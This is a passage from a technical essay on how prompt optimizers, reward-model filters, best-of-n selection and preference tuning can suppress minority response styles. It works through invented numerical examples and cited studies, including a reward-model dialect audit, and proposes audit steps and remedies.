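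If the two invented group averages were the test cases, lexicase selection would choose A when the majority came first and B when the minority did, so each would win half of the time. It would never choose C or D. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) proves that lexicase only selects candidates that are best on at least one case. Lexicase would therefore also reject an invented fifth style that satisfied 69% of the majority and 80% of the minority, even though that style would be the best choice if only one could ship.

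Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, tested whether the specialists matter. They evolved computer programs for eight introductory programming problems, using populations of 1,000. Before choosing parents, they removed the candidates with the worst total error, keeping anywhere from the best 10% to all of them. On all eight problems, lexicase found fewer solutions as the cut became stricter. Tournament selection, which picks the candidate with the lowest total error from a small random sample, showed no significant trend on any of them. Even without the cut, it took only 3.3% of its parents from the half of the population with the worse total error, compared with 7.9% for lexicase.

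The cut by total error resembles a first round in which a developer drops the styles with the lowest pooled means. If only A and C survive that round, no later rule can recover B, even one designed to protect every group. But Helmuth and colleagues valued specialists as a step towards a program that passes every test. Their experiment gives a reason to keep specialists during a search, but it doesn't show whether the final product should include one.

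Small differences in human ratings may be noise, so a filter that keeps only the exact best will often drop a good style by chance. Epsilon-lexicase keeps every candidate within a tolerance of the best, but the result can depend heavily on that tolerance. With the invented group averages, B still wins at a tolerance of 0.10 only when the minority's filter is applied first. At 0.15, B also survives the majority's filter and then wins every time.

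The other problem comes from using fewer test cases to save computation. In *Down-Sampled Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Real-World Symbolic Regression Problems*, Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used a random 10% to 30% of the cases in each generation and put the saved computation into a longer search. The final solutions improved, but the populations became less diverse. If two of 100 cases reflect a minority's taste, a 10% sample contains neither of them 81% of the time, and the minority's favourite has no protection in those generations.

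Some theory also covers direct conflicts, where improving one objective worsens another. Shahbandegan (2024) finds in *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* that both versions of lexicase fail under some settings and perform well under others. Groups with opposite tastes create this kind of conflict, so a developer should check that each group's favourites survive a trial run.

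### Prompt optimizers that keep specialists

Current tools for improving prompts use similar ideas. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) has a language model read a prompt's results and propose a better prompt. It records which prompts scored best on each test example and sets aside any prompt that another matches or beats on every example. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random from the rest, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of examples it leads. If prompt A led on 92 of 100 examples and prompt B on the other eight, B would be chosen for about 8% of revisions.

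GEPA's records are a form of Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without losing on another. A full Pareto front can include more options than the developer needs. For the two invented groups, it contains A, B and C, because C is slightly better than A for the minority. GEPA would exclude C because it keeps only prompts that score highest on at least one objective.

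On four tasks, including question answering and following instructions, this way of choosing prompts raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, notes that GEPA's selection can keep task specialists available.

At the end of the search, however, GEPA returns only the prompt with the highest average, so it may return A even after keeping B for hundreds of revisions. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that setting a prompt aside affects only which prompts get revised, so the prompt stays in the pool with its scores. A developer can therefore apply a coverage rule to the pool before discarding the pool. The version of GEPA in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) already returns several prompts from the front.

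*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer optimizer, uses lexicase directly. 80% of the time, it chooses the next prompt to revise by lexicase, and otherwise it chooses at random. A new prompt can enter its archive by solving an example that no earlier prompt solved, even if the new prompt's average score is low. On five tasks, replacing this method with repeated revision of the best prompt lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 56.4%. Most of the benefit came from keeping several lines of prompts. Lexicase and the rule for unique solutions each added only a little.

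SEPO also has an early cut that could defeat its safeguard. The optimizer discards a new prompt that doesn't beat its parent on three training examples, without testing it on the rest. If 8% of the examples reflected a minority's taste, three random ones would include none of them 78% of the time, rising to 94% for a 2% minority. GEPA has a similar first test on a small batch. The published experiments mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they don't show how either tool would treat differences in taste.

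### Which rule to use

If the developer knows the groups and can offer a style for each, ordinary elimination on each group's own ratings is enough. GFM-Elim is useful when there are more groups than styles and the developer knows which groups can share one. If the developer doesn't know this, AFM-Elim can determine it. All these rules fail when the named groups don't match the relevant differences in taste. Suppose the invented minority made up 8% of every age band. Each band would have the same average rating for each style as the whole population, so a rule that protects age bands would keep A and show no coverage loss.

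AFM-Elim needs a score for every group, so it can't protect groups the developer doesn't know about. Treating each person as a separate objective would let one careless or very unusual rater determine the largest shortfall. For unknown groups, greedy cover on individual votes is more practical, provided each person rates several styles. It can miss a small group if the developer stops after two or three styles, so anyone who wants to protect a 2% group should check which users remain unsatisfied and whether they like the same style.

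When ratings are limited, whom the developer asks matters more than which algorithm processes the answers. The 160 invented ratings that successive halving would collect from random users could instead provide 20 ratings per style from each group. Keeping each group's observed favourite would then preserve B for the minority about 99% of the time. The majority's choice would be less reliable because its preferences are weaker, with B or D coming out ahead about one time in ten, but the developer can easily collect more majority ratings. This shortcut has no general guarantee, and it would work much less well for a minority with a milder preference.

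## Auditing a reward model before using it as a filter

The elimination rules described so far learn from users during selection, so a group with too few ratings can still supply more. A reward model used as a filter receives no new ratings. It scores every answer using what it learned from comparisons its developers collected earlier, from particular raters looking at particular responses. It can therefore reject a style repeatedly without any minority user seeing an example.

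Even a large set of comparisons may contain little evidence about a rare style. Suppose the invented developer collects 50,000 comparisons between randomly sampled answers, and 2% of the answers are in style B. About 2,000 comparisons then compare style B with another style, and the 8% minority judges about 160 of them. A 2% minority would judge about 40. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show how many relevant comparisons it is based on.

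### How the sampled responses affect the scores

The scores also depend on which responses the raters happened to compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\, P(y \text{ beats } z) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_z)}}$$

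for each response y, where π(z) is the share of response z among the sampled responses. The left side is how often y actually wins against the sampled responses, and the right side is how often its score predicts it will win. The fit gets this average right but can be wrong about individual match-ups.

If the fitted scores mispredict even one match-up, a different mix of the same responses would produce different score gaps. Suppose the scores underestimate how often y beats z. If the developer samples z more often, y's average win rate rises above what the old scores predict, so those scores no longer fit. Mixed tastes easily cause such errors, because one score per response usually can't reproduce the choices of groups that disagree.

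The equation also implies that the scores rank responses by their average win rate against the sampled mix. In the invented example, suppose users always pick the style that satisfies their group more often. The table shows how often each style wins under two mixes. A comparison between two answers in the same style counts as half a win.

| Sampled answers (invented numbers) | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
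| 25% in each style | 81.5% | 60.5% | 41.5% | 16.5% |
| 90% in D, the rest split evenly | 90.6% | 87.8% | 92.2% | 45.5% |

B's fitted score is about 2.8 points below A's with the even mix and about 0.3 points above it with the second mix, although nobody's preferences have changed. Everyone prefers B to D, while the minority prefers D to A, so a sample with many D answers raises B's score relative to A's.

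The second mix is deliberately extreme, but a developer could get something like it by sampling from an early model that writes nearly everything in one style. A later model may write differently. Munos and colleagues note that when a developer alternates between tuning and collecting new comparisons, the reward model from one round no longer fits the next. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit whenever they retrain the reward model.

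Small changes in who rates the responses can also change which one a reward model favors. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size with conflicting preferences among three responses. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives one response if a particular group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives a different one if that group is slightly larger.

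Their alternative is a preference model, which compares two responses and estimates what share of people would pick each. In the ideal case, its estimates don't depend on the sampled mix. But in the invented example, it would correctly estimate that 92% of users prefer A to B, so a filter that keeps the majority's choice would still drop B.

### Majority votes before training

Some minority preferences disappear before the reward model is trained, because developers often combine several judgments of the same item into one label. If three random users compare an answer in style A with one in style B, and each picks their own group's favourite, the combined label may hide any disagreement between them.

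| Labels kept for training (invented numbers) | Share that favour B | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual pick | 8% | 2.4 |
| The majority vote of three | 1.8% | 4.0 |
| Only unanimous votes | 0.07% | 7.3 |

The majority vote favours B only if at least two of the three raters belong to the minority, so the reward model learns that almost everybody prefers A. A later audit of the labels can recover the missing votes only if the developer has kept them.

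Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how such choices affect tuned models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, and about three people rated each response. The raters disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in different ways and used each version to tune seven language models with DPO.

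| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after tuning |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Averaging did nearly as well, even though, like majority voting, it leaves one label per response. The benefit may come from keeping information about how strongly people feel, rather than from keeping each dissenting rating. Another test in the study supports this explanation: five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings made from the same data. The full-agreement version probably did badly partly because so few items qualified.

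The study shows that combining labels can noticeably change a model's behavior, but it measured toxicity rather than whether a minority style survived, so it doesn't show how much majority voting harms styles. Storing the individual ratings takes few resources and lets the developer check later whether the dissenting votes came from the same people.

### Audits of dialect

Dialect is the response style that researchers have audited most directly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The study used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers from what it calls White Mainstream English into African American Language, its term for African American English.

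On the translated examples, the reward models' accuracy in giving the better answer the higher score fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. Some of the new mistakes concerned content. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model originally scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the number, but after translation it scored the revealing answer higher.

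Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a filter would remove answers in African American Language, because both answers in each pair were in the same variety. Mire and colleagues therefore also compared the African American Language and mainstream English versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, even when the user's prompt was in African American Language, so a filter based on these scores would push replies towards mainstream English.

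The results were much less clear for 2,365 pairs written by people. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts, and the models scored them without a prompt. The translated texts were closer to a reward model's usual input but may have sounded unnatural. In an earlier test of some of the translation rules, students who speak the dialect rated the translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Neither comparison clearly measures how reward models treat well-written answers in the dialect.

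Yang found that the direction of the bias also changes with the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after a question in standard English and after the same question in African American English. For algorithm questions, scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the standard version. For planning and logic questions, they averaged 0.14 and 0.08 points higher with the dialect version. There was no clear difference for maths. All the effects were small compared with the variation between examples. In one model family, the overall gap changed direction after the underlying model was trained to follow instructions.

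That test changed only the question's dialect, so it doesn't show how the models would score answers written in dialect. Yang also had the models score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. On average, the models gave higher scores to words found only in the dialect texts than to words found only in the standard ones. A developer who checked a list of dialect words might therefore conclude that the filter favours the dialect, when it could still penalize whole answers written in it.

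If the bias varies by topic, a uniform correction, such as adding half a point to every answer in dialect, would overcorrect on some topics and could undercorrect on others.

### Agreement with demographic groups

Switching to another reward model may not help a group if all the available models have similar biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 public opinion questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people's answers more closely overall than others, but the rankings of groups by how well each model matched them were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

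The rankings were most consistent for income groups (a correlation of 0.91) and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.3). Elle also added a description of the person, such as their age or sex, to the prompt. This barely changed the results and often made the match with that group slightly worse.

The study tested older models, mostly in 2024, and it covered opinions on public issues rather than response styles. It is still a reason to test several reward models on the same styles before assuming that a different one will be fairer, and to check whether describing the user has any effect.

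### Scoring a style that the prompt asks for

Newer reward models respond to stated preferences at least some of the time. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, each with four answers that clearly differ in style, varying in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt meant to make that answer the best choice. In a task about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

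A large general-purpose language model instructed to rank the answers had the highest success rate among 24 reward model configurations, at 49.27%, compared with 25% for random choice. The best purpose-built reward model reached 49.16% and was far more consistent. When the prompt was reworded in two ways that kept its meaning, the purpose-built model ranked all four answers in the same order 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the general-purpose model. Its success rate also varied by topic, from 56% for chat to 42% for reasoning tasks.

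A developer's filter often has less information than this, because users rarely say which style they want. If four users send the same question without naming a style, and each wants a different one of the four answers, a filter that receives only the question and the answers must rank them the same way for every user. Its top answer will be right for exactly one of the four users, which is no better than chance.

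Language models wrote all the benchmark's prompts and answers. Zhou and Li checked them with other models and inspected a random 20% by hand, but real users might not agree with every intended match. Some of the failures may therefore be reasonable judgments.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness because they mostly reward agreement with one correct choice. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments per example for *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of how similarly language models answer open-ended questions. They found that reward scores matched human ratings less well for responses on which individual tastes differed, even when overall quality was comparable. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because no single score can match people who disagree. Still, it makes a high benchmark score weak evidence of how well a reward model scores the answers where minority tastes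 matter most.

### A small score gap at a strict cutoff

Even without a large bias, a filter can remove most of a style. Suppose 92% of candidate answers are in style A and 8% are in style B. The scores in each style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and B's average is half a point lower. If we pick one answer in each style at random, the B answer still scores higher 36% of the time.

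| Filter keeps (invented numbers) | A answers that survive | B answers that survive | B's share of the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 51.5% | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Top 10% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Top 1% | 1.1% | 0.25% | 2.0% |

At the 10% cutoff, an answer in style B is less than half as likely to survive as one in style A. The disadvantage grows as the cutoff gets stricter because B has relatively fewer answers at the very top.

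The same half-point gap matters more when scores are closer together. If the filter compares only answers to the same prompt, as when it keeps the best of several samples, differences between easy and hard prompts no longer spread out the scores. With a standard deviation of half a point instead of 1, the survival rates at the 10% cutoff are 10.8% for A and 1.3% for B.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal survival either, so an audit that reports only averages can miss a difference. If both styles have the same average but B's standard deviation is 0.7 points instead of 1, 10.5% of the A answers survive and only 3.7% of the B answers. This could happen if the reward model gives very high scores only for features that B lacks, such as long explanations.

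### An audit procedure

A developer can check most of this before the filter affects any users:

1. Take about 500 prompts from real use, sort them by topic, and write an answer to each in every style. Check that the facts, steps and warnings are the same.
2. Score the answers with exactly the prompt format the filter will use. Calculate the score gap within each pair and average it for each style and topic.
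3. Apply the actual cutoff and count how many answers in each style survive.
4. Show the pairs, unlabelled and in random order, to people in the group that is supposed to value the style. Ask which answer they would rather receive.

The developer has to calculate the cutoff in the third step from the filter's ordinary candidates. If they recalculate it on an audit set that is half style B, more B answers will pass than in real use.

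At the survival rates in the invented example, about 52 A answers and 20 B answers would survive from 500 prompts, which is a clear difference. With five topics of 100 prompts each, only about ten A answers and four B answers would be expected to survive per topic, too few to compare the survival rates reliably. The average score gap is easier to measure. If the gaps within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 points. The first three steps don't require user ratings, so the developer can add prompts with fairly little extra work.

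Rewriting can itself lower an answer's score. If a model rewrites good answers from style A into style B, the B versions may be clumsier. As a control, the developer can have the same model paraphrase the A answers without changing their style. If the paraphrases lose as many points as the B versions, the style is probably not the cause. The developer can also start with answers in style B and rewrite them in style A.

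The fourth step can use few participants if the group has a strong preference. If 80% of its members prefer B, asking forty of them about one pair each would estimate that share to within about 12 percentage points. A breakdown by topic would take more people. The developer should recruit participants based on their past choices, such as a style setting, rather than their demographic identity.

If the group likes the style but few answers in that style survive, the simplest fix is to apply the cutoff separately to each style. Keeping the top 10% of A answers and the top 10% of B answers raises B's share of the survivors from 3.2% to its original 8%. If the bias differs by topic, the developer can also set separate cutoffs for each topic. Separating the styles requires a reliable way to recognize them, and it lowers the score a B answer needs from about 1.25 to 0.78 points above A's average.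 Whether that lower bar is acceptable depends on why B's scores were low.

### When a lower score reflects quality

Some answers deserve their low scores. A short answer may omit a step that the user needs, and a casual answer may be too vague for someone who asked for a legal definition. The filter should reject those answers, even if the style works well for other requests. This is another reason to examine topics separately instead of protecting a style across all of them.

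A bad imitation of a style can also deserve a low score. If members of the group prefer A to the developer's version of B but like examples of B written by people, the developer should improve the prompt that produces B before changing the filter. Lowering the cutoff would only let more bad imitations through. If the group also dislikes the examples written by people, the developer was probably wrong about what the group wanted.

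The hardest cases are those where style and content both differ. A developer can test these by putting a factual error into the answer written in the familiar style and leaving the other answer correct. If the reward model still scores the familiar style higher, the filter is selecting style over correctness, which harms majority users as well. The developer can repeat the test with smaller and larger errors to find how serious an error must be to outweigh the difference in style.

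## Choosing how hard to select with best-of-n

An audit shows how much the reward scores disadvantage a style, and in a best-of-n system, n determines how much that disadvantage matters. Suppose the invented assistant's model writes 10% of its answers in style B. The reward scores of those answers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9, and the scores of all other answers anywhere between 0 and 1. The averages differ by only 0.05, and a random B answer outscores a random other answer 45% of the time.

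### How a style's share falls with n

An answer in style B can win only if no candidate scores above 0.9. Since 9% of the model's answers are in other styles and score above 0.9, all n candidates stay below that level with probability 0.91ⁿ. When they do, every candidate's score is uniform between 0 and 0.9, so style makes no difference and each candidate is equally likely to win. B accounts for 10 of the remaining 91 percentage points, which gives

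$$P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{10}{91} \times 0.91^n \approx 0.1099 \times 0.91^n$$

At n = 16, at least one candidate is in style B 81% of the time, but B wins only 2.4% of the time.

| n (invented scores) | B's share, uniform scores | Average winning score, uniform | B's share, Gumbel scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.495 | 10% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 0.793 | 4.7% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 0.936 | 4.1% |
| 64 | 0.03% | 0.983 | 4.0% |

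The last column uses the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit. Near the top, scores become about e ≈ 2.7 times rarer with each additional unit of its scale. If both groups' scores have the same scale but B's are shifted one unit lower, high scores are about 2.7 times rarer among B answers than among the others, no matter how high the scores are. B's share therefore levels off at (0.1/e) / (0.1/e + 0.9), or about 3.9%.

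B beats a random other answer only 27% of the time in the Gumbel case, compared with 45% in the uniform case, but at n = 64 it survives far better in the Gumbel case. A developer who has only compared pairs of answers can't predict this, because selection with a large n depends on the very highest scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study the same competition between correct and incorrect answers in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the set with the wider spread almost always has the top score once n is large enough, even if its average is lower. If the spreads are equal, the set with the higher average does. In the real reward scores they examined, correct answers scored higher on average but incorrect ones often varied more, so a larger n sometimes lowered accuracy.

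The mathematics holds for any two groups of answers, but applying it to styles is an inference, because that study didn't measure how widely scores vary within a style. Differences in that spread could have a large effect. If B's average is half a point lower and both standard deviations are 1 point, B's share falls from 10% to about 3% at n = 64. If B's standard deviation is 1.25 points instead, its share falls to 7.8% at n = 2 but returns to about 10% by n = 64.

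Selection may cause little noticeable loss of variety at very small n. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that keeping the better of two answers caused no systematic loss in the variety of words across a dataset. In the uniform example, B would still have a 9.1% share at n = 2, so this result doesn't rule out a serious loss at n = 16. A count of distinct words could also miss the loss of one style.

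### What the divergence formula leaves out

Developers often describe how far best-of-n moves a system from the original model with a single number, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages over the answers that the new system gives. The usual formula for best-of-n is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

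Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when each possible response is so unlikely that the n candidates almost never include duplicates, and it becomes exact only as those probabilities approach zero. Long answers often come close to this limit, but short ones may not. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and one always scores higher, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

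Even the exact divergence is a poor measure of what happens to a rare style. Suppose a filter deletes every B answer and leaves the proportions of the others unchanged. Each remaining answer becomes 1/0.9 times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Best-of-4 can have a divergence six times as large, up to 0.64, yet it leaves B with a 7.5% share. The filter's divergence is small because the average covers only answers that the new system still gives. For a style that began at 2%, complete removal would produce a divergence of just 0.02. The developer should therefore count the winning answers in each style as well as reporting the divergence.

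Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single answer from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time. If there are no ties, the win rate is exactly n/(n+1), because the single answer and the n candidates are all equally likely to be the best. Raising n from 16 to 64 then increases the win rate only from 94% to 98.5%, but in the uniform example it almost eliminates B.

### Rejecting answers after the opening words

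Generating n complete answers takes a lot of computation, so some systems score partial answers and stop those that score low. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on mathematics problems. The system writes several solutions in parallel, one step at a time. It scores each step after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and completes only the steps with the best scores. Across three benchmarks, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy. Speculative Rejection, a method described in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026), similarly stops low-scoring best-of-n candidates before they finish.

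The partial scores predicted the final scores well in these tests, with correlations above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Cheshmi and colleagues also prove that the risk of discarding the best candidate falls exponentially as its expected lead grows relative to the noise. But the proof assumes that expected partial scores rank candidates in the same order as expected final scores.

That assumption could fail for styles that reach the point late. If an answer first acknowledges the user's worry, explains the background before giving a recommendation, or begins with a story, its opening could score badly even if the complete answer would score well. This is an inference, because the experiments measured mathematical accuracy and did not compare styles.

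Suppose complete B answers score as well as the others, but their openings score one standard deviation lower. If the system keeps the best-scoring quarter of openings, 27% of the other answers survive, but only 5% of the B answers do. B's share falls from 10% to 2.2% before the final comparison. If the correlation between partial and final scores is 0.90 within each style, it is still 0.86 across all answers, so a high overall correlation is only weak evidence that pruning treats the styles equally.

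The developer can wait longer before the first cut, or compare each opening only with others in the same style. Waiting can help even when only correctness matters. *ESPO* (2026), a training method that stops unpromising attempts early, begins with a warm-up that avoids aggressive cuts until its scorer is informative. Removing the warm-up lowered its score on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, from 46.3 to 44.2.

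### Training on the winners

Lowering n brings back a lost style only if the model hasn't changed. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on the best-of-n winners, so the model generates fewer answers in that style in the next round.

If B's current share is s, the earlier argument gives its share among the winners as

$$s \,(0.9 + 0.1s)^{\,n-1}$$

With n = 4, B's share falls from 10% to 7.5% after one round and 5.6% after two. With n = 16, it falls to 2.4% and then 0.5%. These figures assume that the trained model copies the winners' mix of styles but writes no better within each style. If it also copied their quality perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 would equal one round of best-of-16, because each final answer would be the best of four answers, each already the best of four. B would then end at 2.4% instead of 5.6%.

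*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on answers selected by a reward model maximizes the expected reward, so the procedure eliminates low-scoring styles by design. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, consider users whose tastes also adapt to what the model shows them. If developers train only on answers that users have selected, whichever option has an initial advantage eventually takes over. Adding enough reference data from outside the loop prevents this.

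*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that selection towards a narrow target eventually removes all variety, even when the training set retains every earlier round. But the original data's share of that set keeps shrinking, from half after one round to a third after two. A developer can instead hold that share constant. If half of the training answers in every round come from the original model and half are best-of-16 winners, B levels off at about 5.6%. In the first round, this lowers the average score of the training answers from 0.94 to 0.72.

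*CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of loss in a small model trained to use software tools such as web search. The researchers had GPT-5 score example conversations and kept the 673 with the best answers. After training on these alone, the model used a tool in 52% of tasks, down from 83%. The selected examples averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. Training on both sets restored the tool use and kept the improvement in answer quality.

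The scores may not explain the whole drop, because the selected examples came from a set the researchers had already limited to conversations with at most five tool calls. Tool use is also a behaviour rather than a response style. Still, the researchers lost something they wanted to keep while selecting for good answers. A developer could detect such a loss beforehand by comparing the selected data with the original data.

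### Preference pairs made with best-of-n

Developers also use best-of-n to produce comparisons for training a reward model. They generate n answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a random loser or the worst answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger n has two opposing effects. It widens the differences between the scores the reward model learns, which makes the ranking easier to learn from few examples. But it also concentrates the comparisons on a few top answers, so the data contain less information about how the middle answers compare.

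Most of the evidence about a style like B is in that middle. The following numbers come from the uniform example, with each winner paired with a random loser.

| In the resulting pairs (invented scores) | n = 2 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| B wins against another style | 45% | 17% |
| Score gap this implies, in points | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Pairs of two B answers, per 10,000 | 100 | 27 |

The judge and the answers are the same in both columns. A reward model that could recognize only the style would learn a gap almost eight times as large from the second set. In practice, a reward model also has access to the content. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and losers drawn independently of the winners, the learned scores rank individual answers in the judge's order, so a good B answer would still outrank a poor answer in another style. With limited data, however, the model learns little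 from 27 comparisons about what makes a B answer good.

In the simulations, n = 8 worked better than n = 2 with few comparisons, but with about 131,000 comparisons n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. On real prompts, the larger n was never less accurate. Using 2,048 comparisons with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with n = 2, although the n = 2 set needed only half as many generated answers. If comparisons are cheap, a developer has little reason to use a large n. If they are expensive, the developer can keep the larger n and add some pairs in which both answers are in style B.

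### What the remedies cost

The table compares ways to preserve B in the uniform example. The average reward is the average of the reward model's scores, so it includes any bias against B. A lower average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users are less satisfied.

| Method (invented scores) | B's share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 2.4% | 0.936 |
| Best of 4 | 7.5% | 0.793 |
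| First answer scoring above 0.6 | 8.5% | 0.796 |
| Random choice that favours high scores | 4.3% | 0.896 |
| Best four of 16 | 7.1% | 0.846 |
| Best of 16 within one style, with B for 10% of requests | 10% | 0.932 |
| Personal scores for the 8% who prefer B | 4.0% | 0.934 |

Lowering n is easy but reduces reward a lot. Another option is to stop at the first answer that scores above a fixed threshold. Because this ignores how far an answer exceeds the threshold, it does slightly better than best-of-4 on both measures and needs only 2.5 answers on average. In this example, the threshold has to stay well below 0.9, or B will disappear entirely. Jacobson and colleagues point out that generating answers one at a time is slow for users. Their method generates one batch and adds a second only when the expected improvement justifies the wait and the computation.

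Random selection protects rare styles less than one might expect. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) propose *Uniform Race*, which approximates any chosen mix of answers. It divides each candidate's weight by a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the candidate with the highest result. For the table, each additional 0.1 points of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e. The result is almost the same as best-of-9, which gives B a 4.7% share and has an average reward of 0.894. If the developer sets the weights so that B keeps 10% of the total, Uniform Race's average reward falls only from 0.896 to 0.890. Shin and colleagues note that no selection rule can return an answer that is missing from the candidates. With 16 candidates, B is missing 19% of the time.

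For training data, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, accept each candidate with probability

$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{(r-\mu)/(\sigma\beta)}\right)$$

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that prompt. A larger β admits more low-scoring answers. Every above-average answer gets in whatever the value of β, so even the strictest setting would leave B with 9.0% of the accepted answers in the uniform example, at an average reward of 0.743. But randomness offers little protection against a reward that penalizes something directly. Ge and colleagues wanted shorter reasoning, so their reward subtracted points for its length. Training with this kind of random filtering reduced the share of responses containing explicit reasoning by up to about 95%.

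Keeping several winners is a better compromise for training. The best four of 16 answers have a higher average reward than the winners of four separate best-of-4 contests, with nearly the same share of B answers. Both methods generate 16 answers, but keeping the best four of 16 gives the developer four answers to one prompt instead of one answer to each of four prompts. A product could also show users the top four, which would include at least one B answer 25% of the time, but users would have to read more.

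Of the remedies in the table, selecting within a style lowers the overall average least, provided the model can write in style B on request. The developer generates all 16 candidates in the style a user has chosen and returns the best. If the developer instead picks the best style B answer from the ordinary 16 candidates, there are usually only one or two to choose from, and the overall average falls to about 0.90.

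Personal scores help less than this when B is rare among the candidates. Suppose that, for the 8% who prefer B, a personalized reward model rescales the scores of B answers to range from 0 to 1 and those of all other answers to range from 0 to 0.9. At n = 16, these users get B 23% of the time, and their average personal score rises only from 0.847 to 0.863. Generating all 16 candidates in style B would raise it to 0.941. With personal scores, a larger n increases B's share for these users, to 52% at n = 64. These figures assume that the developer can predict personal taste accurately. Kirk and colleagues found that tuning to people's own earlier ratings barely helped, which is a reason to start with a style setting.

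## How preference tuning turns a majority into near-uniformity

Unlike best-of-n, preference tuning changes how often the model itself writes each style. The usual training objective favours a much more lopsided split among the model's answers than exists among raters, so a style preferred by a modest majority of raters can end up in nearly all of the model's answers.

### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

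RLHF looks for the policy π, a probability for each possible response, that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before preference tuning, and β sets how heavily the KL divergence in the second sum counts. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This is only true if r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two responses, this gives

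$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(2)} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(2)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

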